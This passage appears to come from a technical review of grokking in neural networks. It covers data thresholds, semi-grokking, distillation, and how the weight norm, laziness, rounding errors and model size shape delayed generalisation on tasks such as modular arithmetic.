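Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here, the network trained on fewer examples of the same task, with no new material. The result is hard to explain if a network keeps a general rule once it has found one. It is consistent with training continuing to favour whichever solution fits the current data more efficiently.

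### Partial generalisation near the threshold

Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits and get only some of the unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*. Under their theory it can happen but doesn't have to, because one circuit may take over completely. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one run they describe in detail finished at 83% test accuracy.

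Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for another 10 million epochs. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy went to 100%. The team guesses that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit. They also expect that many of the six would have generalised fully with more time, so semi-grokking may often be temporary.

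This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. Six runs out of 200 is not many, and finding none would not have refuted the theory. The pauses also make it harder to describe training as one memorising circuit competing with one rule. Varma and colleagues explain the sharpness of grokking by a gap between two clusters of circuits, with none of intermediate efficiency, but the pauses suggest that the generalising circuits differ quite a lot from each other.

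The team's own results are also evidence against a single threshold. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that started with the rule and then ungrokked reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

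We therefore need to distinguish the amount of data at which the best available rule becomes more efficient than memorising from the amount at which training from scratch finds a rule. The 800 to 1,000 examples are closer to the first threshold, and the experiments that count how many networks grok measure the second.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured this as a success rate over many seeds. The network had only 11,856 weights, and one of its tasks was to compute ab + cd modulo 10 from four digits. A run counted as a success if accuracy on unseen inputs ever reached 70%. None of the ten runs succeeded when trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible inputs, compared with four of ten at 20% and all ten at 30%. At 20%, a single run could have suggested either that the network generalises or that it doesn't.

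Even runs with the same seed can have different outcomes there. When Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which only changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, but the overall success rate didn't detectably change. These networks generalised soon after fitting their training data, so the results are more relevant to the data threshold than to the delay.

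### Enough examples to fix the representation

Another explanation for a threshold doesn't depend on how demanding memorisation is. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues argue that a network needs enough examples to determine how it should arrange its embeddings. They call their account an effective theory, a physics term for a description that leaves out most of the details.

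Their main model learns ordinary addition, without wrapping round. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs, E_i + E_j, and passes the result to a *decoder*, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same input for both sums and must give the same answer, 14, so the network generalises from 6 + 8 to 5 + 9.

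Training creates parallelograms when two training sums have the same total, provided that the decoder fits them exactly and never gives the same answer to two different inputs. These parallelograms can then imply others. Liu and colleagues work through the case of the numbers 0 to 5:

- 0 + 4 = 1 + 3 forces E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3.
- 1 + 5 = 2 + 4 forces E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4.
- Adding these equations and cancelling gives E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3. A network that knows 0 + 5 can now also answer 2 + 3.
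- 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 puts E_1 halfway between E_0 and E_2.
- 2 + 4 = 3 + 3 puts E_3 halfway between E_2 and E_4.

Together these equations force all six embeddings to be evenly spaced on a straight line. Liu and colleagues count eight samples out of 21 possible sums, but 2 + 4 appears twice, so seven different sums are enough. The decoder would still need at least one example of each remaining total to learn its answer.

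With fewer sums in the training data, the embeddings can fit them in an arrangement that doesn't follow the rule. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that a network needs about 40% of the 55 possible sums to learn the rule, and trained networks switched from memorising to generalising at about the same fraction.

The theory also explains why more data shortens the delay. Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with a simpler one, the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over pairs of training sums with equal totals, divided by the total squared size of the embeddings. Training removes the slowest remaining error at a rate λ, so the time to reach the right arrangement is proportional to 1/λ. λ is usually zero below the threshold and grows on average with the amount of data above it, consistent with the shorter delays Power and colleagues measured. Real networks showed the same trend,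 though their times didn't match the predictions exactly.

The two theories make different predictions about what happens when we remove training data from a network that has already learned the rule. In Liu and colleagues' simplified loss, the evenly spaced arrangement still satisfies every remaining equation, so nothing would push the embeddings away from it. Ungrokking therefore needs another cause, which can be the pressure to keep weights small. Varma and colleagues also object that the effective theory covers one kind of addition in a very restricted network and doesn't explain semi-grokking. Still, both constraints could apply to the same network: the data must be sufficient to determine a general solution, and that solution must require smaller weights than memorising.

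Having enough data doesn't guarantee that a network learns the rule either. Liu and colleagues trained their model on 45 of the 55 sums and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. They sorted the results into four phases, using 90% accuracy as the cutoff.

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between them |
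|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

A fast-learning decoder with little weight decay led to memorisation, because it could fit almost any arrangement of the embeddings before they became organised. With very strong weight decay, it led to confusion. Grokking occurred at training settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and Liu and colleagues regard it as a sign that the settings were badly chosen. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed the delay and brought generalisation in under 1,000 steps.

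### How much data is enough?

The thresholds so far range from 6% to 40% of all possible inputs, and there is no reason to expect a universal figure. Tian's result is that about M log M examples are enough for addition modulo M. The full table has M² entries, so the required share shrinks roughly as (log M)/M as the table grows. It falls by a factor of about three between M = 23 and M = 113. His experiments closely followed the predicted curve.

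In Ootani's experiments, a larger modulus usually required training on a larger share of the inputs. The results are compatible, because Ootani's inputs were always digits from 0 to 9, so raising the modulus gave the network more answers to tell apart without making the table bigger.

The amount of data a network needs also depends on how it learns. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network whose features barely change during training needs a constant fraction of the modular addition table, however large the table is. Only networks that form new features can achieve the savings that Tian describes.

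More data past the threshold usually makes generalisation faster, but So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found an exception. They trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores that the Needleman–Wunsch method uses to align two strings of letters, such as DNA sequences. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when the dataset was of intermediate size, and needed more when it was larger. They found no such slowdown for three-digit multiplication.

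So and colleagues also attached four random binary digits to each target table. No rule predicts these digits, so the networks had to memorise them. Memorising them took longer with more examples, and on large datasets the networks learned the 36-entry tables before the four digits. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' premise that memorising gets harder as data grows, although So and colleagues measured time rather than norm.

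To find out why extra data can slow a network down, So and colleagues used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and its two neighbours'. In one automaton, Rule 90, no single cell helps to predict the result if the inputs are evenly distributed. But a small random sample contains some chance correlations that do help, and these fade as the sample grows. When the team added such correlations to the training data, the networks generalised faster on the same unbiased test. This suggests that slight unevenness in a small dataset can help a network start learning the rule.

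### Grokking below the threshold

A network can also learn more from the same number of examples through *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" network that has already been trained. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher on 35% of the table until it grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113. They then trained students on the same operations modulo 107. Networks trained without the teacher never generalised with 25% of the table or less, and the runs at 20% lasted 30,000 iterations. With the teacher, students generalised quickly at both 25% and 20%.

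Singh and colleagues describe generalisation from less than 25% of the data as impossible in ordinary training, but Varma and colleagues' run with 12% of the table reached 100% accuracy after about 18 million updates. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that 25% is roughly the least data from which ordinary training can generalise within tens of thousands of updates. It doesn't mark the point at which memorising becomes more efficient than the rule. So distillation sped up a result that ordinary training might have reached much later, and it hasn't been shown to work where memorising is more efficient. The students also generalised without weight decay while their norms rose, which Singh and colleagues treat as evidence against the efficiency theory, as part of a wider dispute over weight decay.

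It is unclear what the teacher passed on. A circuit built from waves that repeat every 113 numbers would give wrong answers when the numbers wrap around at 107. Singh and colleagues matched the student's outputs to the teacher's at the operation symbol instead of at the end, where the answer appears, hoping to transfer something about addition in general.

The case is simpler when teacher and student learn the same task. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 and stopped training before, during or after the teachers generalised. The students learned from *soft labels*, the teacher's probabilities for all 113 answers. The team could flatten these probabilities, which makes the differences between the wrong answers more visible, or sharpen them until they almost matched ordinary labels.

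Students needed less data and generalised almost at once when they were trained on flattened labels from a teacher that had generalised. When the labels were sharpened, the choice of teacher made no difference, and students given 70% of the teacher's examples (21% of the whole table) failed to generalise.

The efficiency theory may explain this, though neither team tested that explanation. A student that memorises soft labels has to store 113 numbers for each example instead of one answer, while a student with the teacher's rule gets all 113 from the same circuit. If the extra numbers doubled what memorising requires in the invented example above, from 0.2 to 0.4 per example, the critical size would fall from 300 to 150.

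Soft labels can also keep a student from learning the rule. When the teacher had only memorised, students trained on flattened labels copied it and failed on new sums, even after training five times as long as the teacher. Given enough of the teacher's examples, they could also reproduce memorised answers that they had never been shown. A critical size measured with ordinary labels therefore doesn't apply to distillation, where the same number of examples can lead to the rule or to memorisation, depending on what the teacher has learned.

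## Does shrinking the weights cause the delayed jump?

In Nanda and colleagues' run, test loss fell suddenly just as the weights were shrinking sharply, and the efficiency theory gives a reason why weight decay would favour the rule. But the shrinking could be a by-product of the change rather than its cause. If it is a cause, a falling weight norm could be necessary for late generalisation, a small enough norm could be sufficient for generalisation, or the norm could only affect the timing. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing the norm directly or by keeping it fixed.

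### A moderate norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that networks generalise when their parameter norm lies in a moderate range. To find this range, they fixed a network's norm at each of many values, trained it as well as possible at that norm and measured its test loss. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped, because it is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data and stays near zero above some norm. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data but do poorly on test data until weight decay slowly lowers its norm to the range where it generalises.

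The first test used a "student" network that learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network from 100 examples. With starting weights twice the usual size, the student never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with a lot. With starting weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at all three levels of weight decay.

Large starting weights also produced delays on natural data. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted those 1,000 images. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though the rise was gradual. With 200 molecules and starting weights three times the usual size,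 test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000, and this run had no weight decay. The reviews and molecules produced no delay with ordinary starting weights. The researchers had to choose small datasets and unusual starting weights to get the effect.

Modular addition needs no such help, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the larger weights that memorising requires. While the embeddings are disorganised, the later layers have to sort about p² pairs for a modulus p. Once the embeddings are well organised, those layers only have to distinguish about p totals, which takes smaller weights. So a norm that suits memorising is too large for the rule. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised.

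When they held the norm of such a transformer at 80% of the usual starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This is better evidence than the correlation in Nanda and colleagues' run, because the team intervened on the norm. The result suggests that the delay occurs because the norm grows too large. It doesn't show that a network has to shrink its weights to generalise, since the norm never shrank in this experiment.

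### How long should the shrinking take?

Liu and colleagues also derived an estimate of the delay. Suppose that once a network has fitted its training set, the training loss hardly affects the weights any more and only weight decay moves them. In the usual implementation, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If the norm starts at w₀, then after t steps it is

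w(t) = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀e^(−ηλt).

If the network generalises when its norm reaches some value w_c, we can set w(t) equal to w_c and solve for t:

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ).

Doubling the weight decay therefore halves the delay. The starting norm matters much less, since only its logarithm appears in the formula.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports experiments on transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from half the table. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay removed 0.1% of each weight per step. The squared norm fell from about 3,900 when a network had fitted its training set to about 300 after it had generalised, so the norm itself fell by a factor of about 3.6. The formula then gives a delay of ln(3.6)/0.001, or about 1,280 steps. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 186. The estimate is probably too long because a network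 can reach high test accuracy before its norm has finished falling.

With a hundredth of the weight decay, the same formula gives 128,000 steps. That paper's training runs normally lasted at most 50,000 steps, so some of the networks that didn't generalise with weak weight decay may have needed more time.

The formula predicts the effect of the training settings well. Over 293 runs on several tasks, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. Liu and colleagues found the same for weight decay in a transformer, over a roughly hundredfold range. On MNIST, though, networks with very weak weight decay generalised sooner than the formula predicts, so something besides weight decay must have been helping them.

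The formula is less accurate for individual runs. Two of the ten runs in the example started from nearly the same norm, and the paper's version of the formula predicted delays of 1,368 and 1,291 steps. The measured delays were 800 and 1,400 steps, so the run predicted to have the longer delay had the shorter one.

The paper also seems to misinterpret the rate of shrinking. It measures a rate of 0.0014 per step, expects 0.001 from weight decay alone, and concludes that AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, shrinks the weights about 40% faster than weight decay alone. But 0.0014 is the rate for the *squared* norm, which would shrink at about 0.002 per step if every weight lost 0.001 of its value. So the weights shrank more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, presumably because the training loss was still pushing them outwards. The assumption that weight decay acts alone after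 memorisation is therefore only roughly right.

### Holding the norm still

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers tested whether the norm controls the delay. They trained attention-free networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. Without intervention, these networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 55. This value varied by only 1 to 2% when the team trained on anywhere from 30 to 65% of the table. It fell from 63 at the weakest weight decay setting to 49 at the strongest, and it grew with the modulus.

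Although the value is so consistent, the norm doesn't have to fall to 55 for a network to generalise. The team let networks memorise their training data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. All the networks generalised, even those held well above 55, but the time they took varied enormously.

| Norm during training | Compared with the norm at which free networks generalised | Median steps to generalise |
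|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 130% | about 28,000 |

The times grow roughly exponentially with the norm, and each extra 10% about doubles the wait. The growth slows down near 130%. (The last median is slightly too low, because a few of the 16 networks still hadn't generalised when the runs ended at 30,000 steps. With a longer limit in a later experiment, all of them did.)

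None of the networks whose weight norm was held at 130% generalised before step 20,000. The team had earlier stopped training at step 20,000 and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. A network that doesn't generalise during an experiment may only need more training, so any claim that grokking *requires* a particular condition has to account for that possibility.

Truong and colleagues also considered whether the learning rate could explain this. The same update changes large weights proportionally less than small ones, so a higher norm acts partly like a lower learning rate. But raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. The highest norm in the table is only about 1.5 times the lowest, yet the wait is 19 times as long, so proportionally smaller updates can't account for most of the difference.

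The effect depends on keeping the norm high. When the team rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. The speed-up at low norms looked no different from the effect of stronger weight decay. The best evidence that the norm itself matters is therefore the delay at high norms, which weight decay cannot produce.

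A third 2026 study, by Manir and Rupa, suggests that different architectures generalise at similar norms. According to Truong and colleagues, it compared five networks of the same width and found an average weight size of 0.0219 at the jump, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Networks using the ReLU activation function and the smoother GELU generalised at identical norms, although one took 6.9 times as long as the other. But Manir and Rupa trained only one network per configuration. The 15% spread is also large enough to matter, since a 15% increase in norm more than tripled the waiting time in Truong and colleagues' experiment.

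### Generalising late while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found networks that grokked while their weight norm increased. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay. This was an easier case than most because the networks trained on 90% of the addition table, and the loss was squared error instead of cross-entropy. But the result is a counterexample to the claim that late generalisation always requires the norm to fall.

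Their explanation depends on whether a network changes its internal features. In *lazy training*, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the network's output f for an input x is nearly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The random starting weights determine the gradient ∇f(w₀, x), which acts as a fixed list of features. Training only finds the best way to combine them. In *rich training*, the weights move far enough to form new features. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data lazily, with features that are wrong for the task, and forms better ones later.

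Kumar and colleagues control how lazy training is by multiplying the network's output by a number α. If α is 100, the weights have to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit its training set before its features change much. Larger starting weights have a similar effect, so Kumar and colleagues argue that Liu and colleagues' networks grokked because their large starting weights made training lazy.

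They tested this on the earlier experiments and found that changing α can remove the delay even when the starting norm stays the same. In the MNIST experiment, they removed the delay by lowering α while keeping the large starting weights. In the teacher and student experiment, they could remove or lengthen the delay. With Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which uses attention, cross-entropy and weight decay, the delay had almost disappeared at α = 0.15.

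Laziness causes a delay only when the starting features suit the task badly and the amount of data is in the right range. Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a task where the answer is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this task, while a network that can learn which weighted sum matters needs only on the order of D. Ignoring constants, when D is 100, that means 10,000 examples rather than 100. Between those sizes, a lazy network fits its training set but fails on new inputs until it forms the right features.

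In this task, test loss rises at first because the starting features favour linear functions, so the network starts by fitting a linear function to a target that has no linear part. Networks whose starting features suited the task worse took longer to generalise, but some ended with a lower test loss because they had to learn good features instead of relying on mediocre ones.

Truong and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the norm or laziness is the cause, because a network with large weights is usually also lazier. The lazy-to-rich account has the advantage of covering cases where the norm rises, but it doesn't give a formula for how long the change takes. Kumar and colleagues also leave open why weight decay so often seems to help. One possibility they mention is that it forces a network's features to change.

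The mathematical model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also shows a delay without weight decay. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Golechha that reports grokking on MNIST and film reviews without weight decay, even as the weight norm rose.

### An early preference and a late one

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, a 2023 paper by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues, connects laziness with the norm. Early in training, a network with large starting weights tends toward a lazy solution because one lies close by. Late in training, it tends toward solutions with a small norm or a large *margin*, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. This late tendency is always present, but it is too weak to matter until the network has fitted its training data and the training loss has less influence on the weights. Grokking occurs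 when the early tendency leads to a solution that doesn't generalise and the late one leads to a solution that does.

Lyu and colleagues proved that larger starting weights or weaker weight decay lengthen the delay, and that the delay is proportional to 1/λ, according to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025). The simple estimate gives the same dependence on weight decay.

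The late preference can arise without a falling norm, though. Even without weight decay, gradient descent on cross-entropy can increase a network's margin relative to its norm while the margin and the norm both keep growing.

Notsawo and colleagues extended the idea to other forms of regularisation. They proved that, under certain conditions, training with a weak penalty first fits the data and then moves towards whatever solution the penalty favours. The number of steps in the second stage is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the penalty.

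They tested this on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the table. Instead of weight decay, some networks had an *ℓ1 penalty* on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many weights to zero. Others had a *nuclear norm* penalty, which favours weight matrices that combine only a few independent patterns. Both kinds of network grokked, and weaker penalties gave longer delays. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose while the network generalised.

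Whether a penalty leads to the right solution depends on the task. Suppose two unknown numbers are really a = 1 and b = 0, and our only measurement is that 2a + b = 2. Many pairs fit it. Weight decay favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares:

| Solution | 2a + b | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 (true) | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

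Weight decay therefore leads to the wrong pair, even though it fits the measurement exactly. An ℓ1 penalty leads to the true one.

Notsawo and colleagues proved that weight decay generally fails in this way when there are more unknowns than measurements. When they ran such an experiment with large starting values, the error in the recovered numbers dropped suddenly as the norm fell, as in grokking, but training settled on a wrong solution. They call this "grokking without understanding", after earlier work by Levi and colleagues. The example is linear and much simpler than a transformer, but it shows that a small norm helps only when the right solution has a small norm.

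According to Truong and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. They extracted a sparse network, in which many of the weights are zero, and it generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm. So the overall size of the weights doesn't fully determine how quickly a network generalises.

### When rounding errors stop learning

Even if networks can grok without weight decay, many don't. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this failure to the way computers round numbers.

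Prieto and colleagues call it *naïve loss minimisation* when a network lowers its cross-entropy only by scaling up all its logits in proportion, which doesn't change its answers. They found that after memorisation, the updates pointed largely in this direction, especially in the output layer. They argue that this delays generalisation because most of each update goes into making the existing answers more confident.

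Eventually the logits get so far apart that the softmax loses information to rounding. Suppose the right answer's logit is 17 higher than a wrong answer's. If the right answer contributes 1 to the sum in the softmax, the wrong one contributes e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004. In the common 32-bit number format, adding such a small number to 1 gives exactly 1. If this happens with every wrong answer, the right answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The example then no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

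They observed it in networks learning addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when rounding errors affected a large share of the examples. It rose higher with 64-bit numbers, which round less coarsely, and stopped lower with 16-bit numbers. When the networks trained on 40% of the addition table, the errors came so early that test accuracy never began to rise, even at 64 bits.

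To avoid the errors, the team replaced the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 when x is at least 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) when x is negative.

With this version, called StableMax, the same kind of network grokked when trained on 40% of the table without regularisation, and its norm rose substantially. StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects. The comparison of number formats is better evidence that rounding itself stops learning, because changing the format leaves the mathematical problem unchanged.

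They also tried to remove the delay by preventing naïve loss minimisation. Their method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each update that would only make the weights larger or smaller. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without an initial memorising phase. With plain gradient descent, these updates are at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem they increase the norm slightly and never reduce it. The network therefore generalised quickly without its weights shrinking.

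On this account, weight decay helps because it stops the logits from growing, which prevents rounding errors and lets the rest of the update take effect. This might also explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks needed regularisation and Power and colleagues' division network did not. Power and colleagues trained on half the table, while Nanda and colleagues trained on only 30%, and a larger training set would delay the rounding errors. Nobody seems to have tested this on those networks, which also differed in other ways.

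Training with squared error doesn't keep enlarging a network's logits, because they would overshoot their targets. Prieto and colleagues think this is why Kumar and colleagues' networks could grok without regularisation. But they also found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, so removing the pressure to enlarge the logits isn't always enough.

### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of timing?

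The weight norm does not have to shrink for a network to generalise late. It rose in Kumar and colleagues' networks, in the networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty and in those trained with StableMax, and all of them generalised late. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* offers a proof that a delay requires the memorising solution to have the larger norm. But the proof covers only training with weight decay and rules out only delays that a falling norm would produce, so it is compatible with these counterexamples.

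A small norm isn't sufficient either. In the same paper, replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent at otherwise identical settings shrank the weights almost to zero, and the network never fitted its training set. In experiments with modulus 31, Truong and colleagues held networks at 85% of the norm at which unconstrained networks generalised. The constrained networks memorised their training data but did not generalise before the run ended.

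The amount of weight decay also has to be right, and it takes many runs to see its effect. A study from July 2026 trained networks from many random seeds at four strengths of weight decay. As the strength increased, the share of networks that generalised went from 20% to 27% to 90%, and then to 0%. Someone who trained just one network at the first setting and one at the third would have a 26% chance of getting the same outcome from both and concluding that weight decay makes no difference, and a 2% chance of getting the opposite of the true pattern. A comparison of the last two settings would suggest that weight decay prevents generalisation. Any result from one network per setting, such as Manir and Rupa's, therefore needs caution.

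The claim about timing has the strongest support, but only for some networks. Truong and colleagues repeated their experiment on a transformer without *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. Raising the weight norm from 85% to 115% of its natural value increased the time to generalise from 718 steps to 73,966, an even larger effect than in the original experiment. With LayerNorm, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most roughly doubled the time to generalise.

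LayerNorm undoes most changes in the size of the weights before it, so making those weights larger hardly affects the output. In a network with LayerNorm, the total norm at the jump varied a lot with training set size. Only the norm of the last weights, which come after the final LayerNorm and set the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. The norm therefore controls when a network generalises to the extent that it controls the size of the network's outputs. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, α also changes the size of the outputs, and in Prieto and colleagues', ⊥Grad restrains it.

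## When does a network learn the rule without memorising first?

Some networks generalise without a plateau in test accuracy. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by making training less lazy, and Prieto and colleagues did so by changing the updates. We can think of the outcome as depending on how long a network needs to memorise its training set (T_mem) and how long it needs to learn the general rule (T_gen). If T_mem is much shorter, the network memorises first and generalises later, as in grokking. If T_gen is shorter, the network learns the rule and fits the training examples with it before it can memorise them, so training and test accuracy rise together.

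In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye used this race to predict how large a transformer must be to grok. They first had to find out how much a network can memorise.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on strings of random symbols. The strings have no pattern, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. Specifying one of V equally likely symbols takes log₂V bits. A model that gives the right symbol a probability q reduces this to −log₂q bits, and the total saving over the dataset is the amount the model has memorised.

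As the team enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no more information about the data.

Other measurements give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on each fact 1,000 times, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 in their transformers. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which probably make arbitrary answers harder to store. Capacity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the number of weights.

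Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full, and that models trained on still more data store less about individual examples and learn more reusable patterns. They describe this as the start of grokking, although they compared datasets of different sizes, not stages of one training run. Song and Ye's experiments are evidence against one possible reading of this result, that a network with spare capacity will memorise.

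### Larger networks memorise first

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half the table for division modulo each of ten primes from 97 to 139. They varied the network's width and used ten random seeds at each size. T_gen was the number of epochs before a network got 99% of unseen divisions right. To measure T_mem, they trained networks of the same size on random examples with random labels until training accuracy reached 99%. This random data had the same number of bits as the division table.

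As the networks got larger, the results went through three regimes:

- **Underfitting:** the smallest networks did badly on both training and test examples.
- **Immediate generalisation:** somewhat larger networks learned the rule without a consistent delay.
- **Grokking:** in the largest networks, test accuracy rose after training accuracy with every seed.

For the prime p = 113, for instance, half the table gives 6,328 training examples. The output can be any of 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so a random label takes log₂115, or 6.85, bits to store. Memorising the training set therefore takes about 43,300 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

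Many networks with enough capacity to memorise the data still generalised at once, so capacity alone doesn't decide the outcome. Training can take a long time to fill that capacity. Two networks with about 114,000 parameters, twice the number needed, took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to fit the random data. Song and Ye's fitted formula for T_gen gives about 235 epochs for a network of that size to learn division.

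Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of a network's capacity that the data would take up:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11f)

For p = 113, this gives the following times.

| Parameters | Share of capacity, f | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.276 | 259 |
| 500,000 | 0.110 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 22 |

A network with five times as many parameters memorises almost twelve times as fast. The time to generalise, T_gen, falls more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters among the smaller networks, so in large enough networks memorisation comes first. Song and Ye suggest that storing one example disturbs others that share the same weights, and that this interference gets worse as the network fills up. They can derive an exponential from a simplified version of this idea, but they can't derive the full behaviour of a transformer.

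The formula underestimates how many epochs nearly full networks need. For the two networks with 114,000 parameters, it gives about 2,700 epochs, a quarter of what they needed. The runs behind the formula were limited to 5,000 epochs, and Song and Ye excluded from the averages any that hadn't fitted the data by then, so the slowest cases are missing from the fit.

### How well does the race predict grokking?

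Song and Ye compared the size at which the two measured times cross with the smallest size at which all ten networks had a delay. The two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes. Adding the crossing point also improved predictions based on the prime alone or on capacity alone. But consistent delays began at sizes about 32% smaller than the crossing point.

Part of this offset may come from counting any delay, however short, as grokking. At p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters already showed a delay with every seed, but the shortest was two epochs. Under the fitted formulas, a network this size would take about 190 epochs to generalise and over 1,000 to memorise, so a two-epoch delay is poor evidence that it memorised first.

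The team recorded training accuracy with dropout on, which lowers accuracy, and test accuracy with dropout off. When they measured training accuracy on the random data with dropout off, T_mem was 2 to 14 times shorter, and the change was largest in narrow networks. Some networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have fitted their training examples earlier than the curves suggest.

Another weakness is that memorisation can affect T_gen. A network learning division can store some of its training answers, which may slow down or speed up its progress towards the rule. Measurements on random labels isolate memorisation, but nobody has an equally clean way to measure learning the rule by itself. T_gen and the delay also come from the same test accuracy curves, so the match between them is partly built in.

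Song and Ye also varied the training settings, and the crossing point still tended to be larger where grokking began at a larger size. But the offset between the two points varied, and often they couldn't locate both. When they varied the strength of weight decay, they located both in only 19 of 42 cases. Their results for deeper networks and different starting weights were inconclusive.

### Does grokking stop when the table is large enough?

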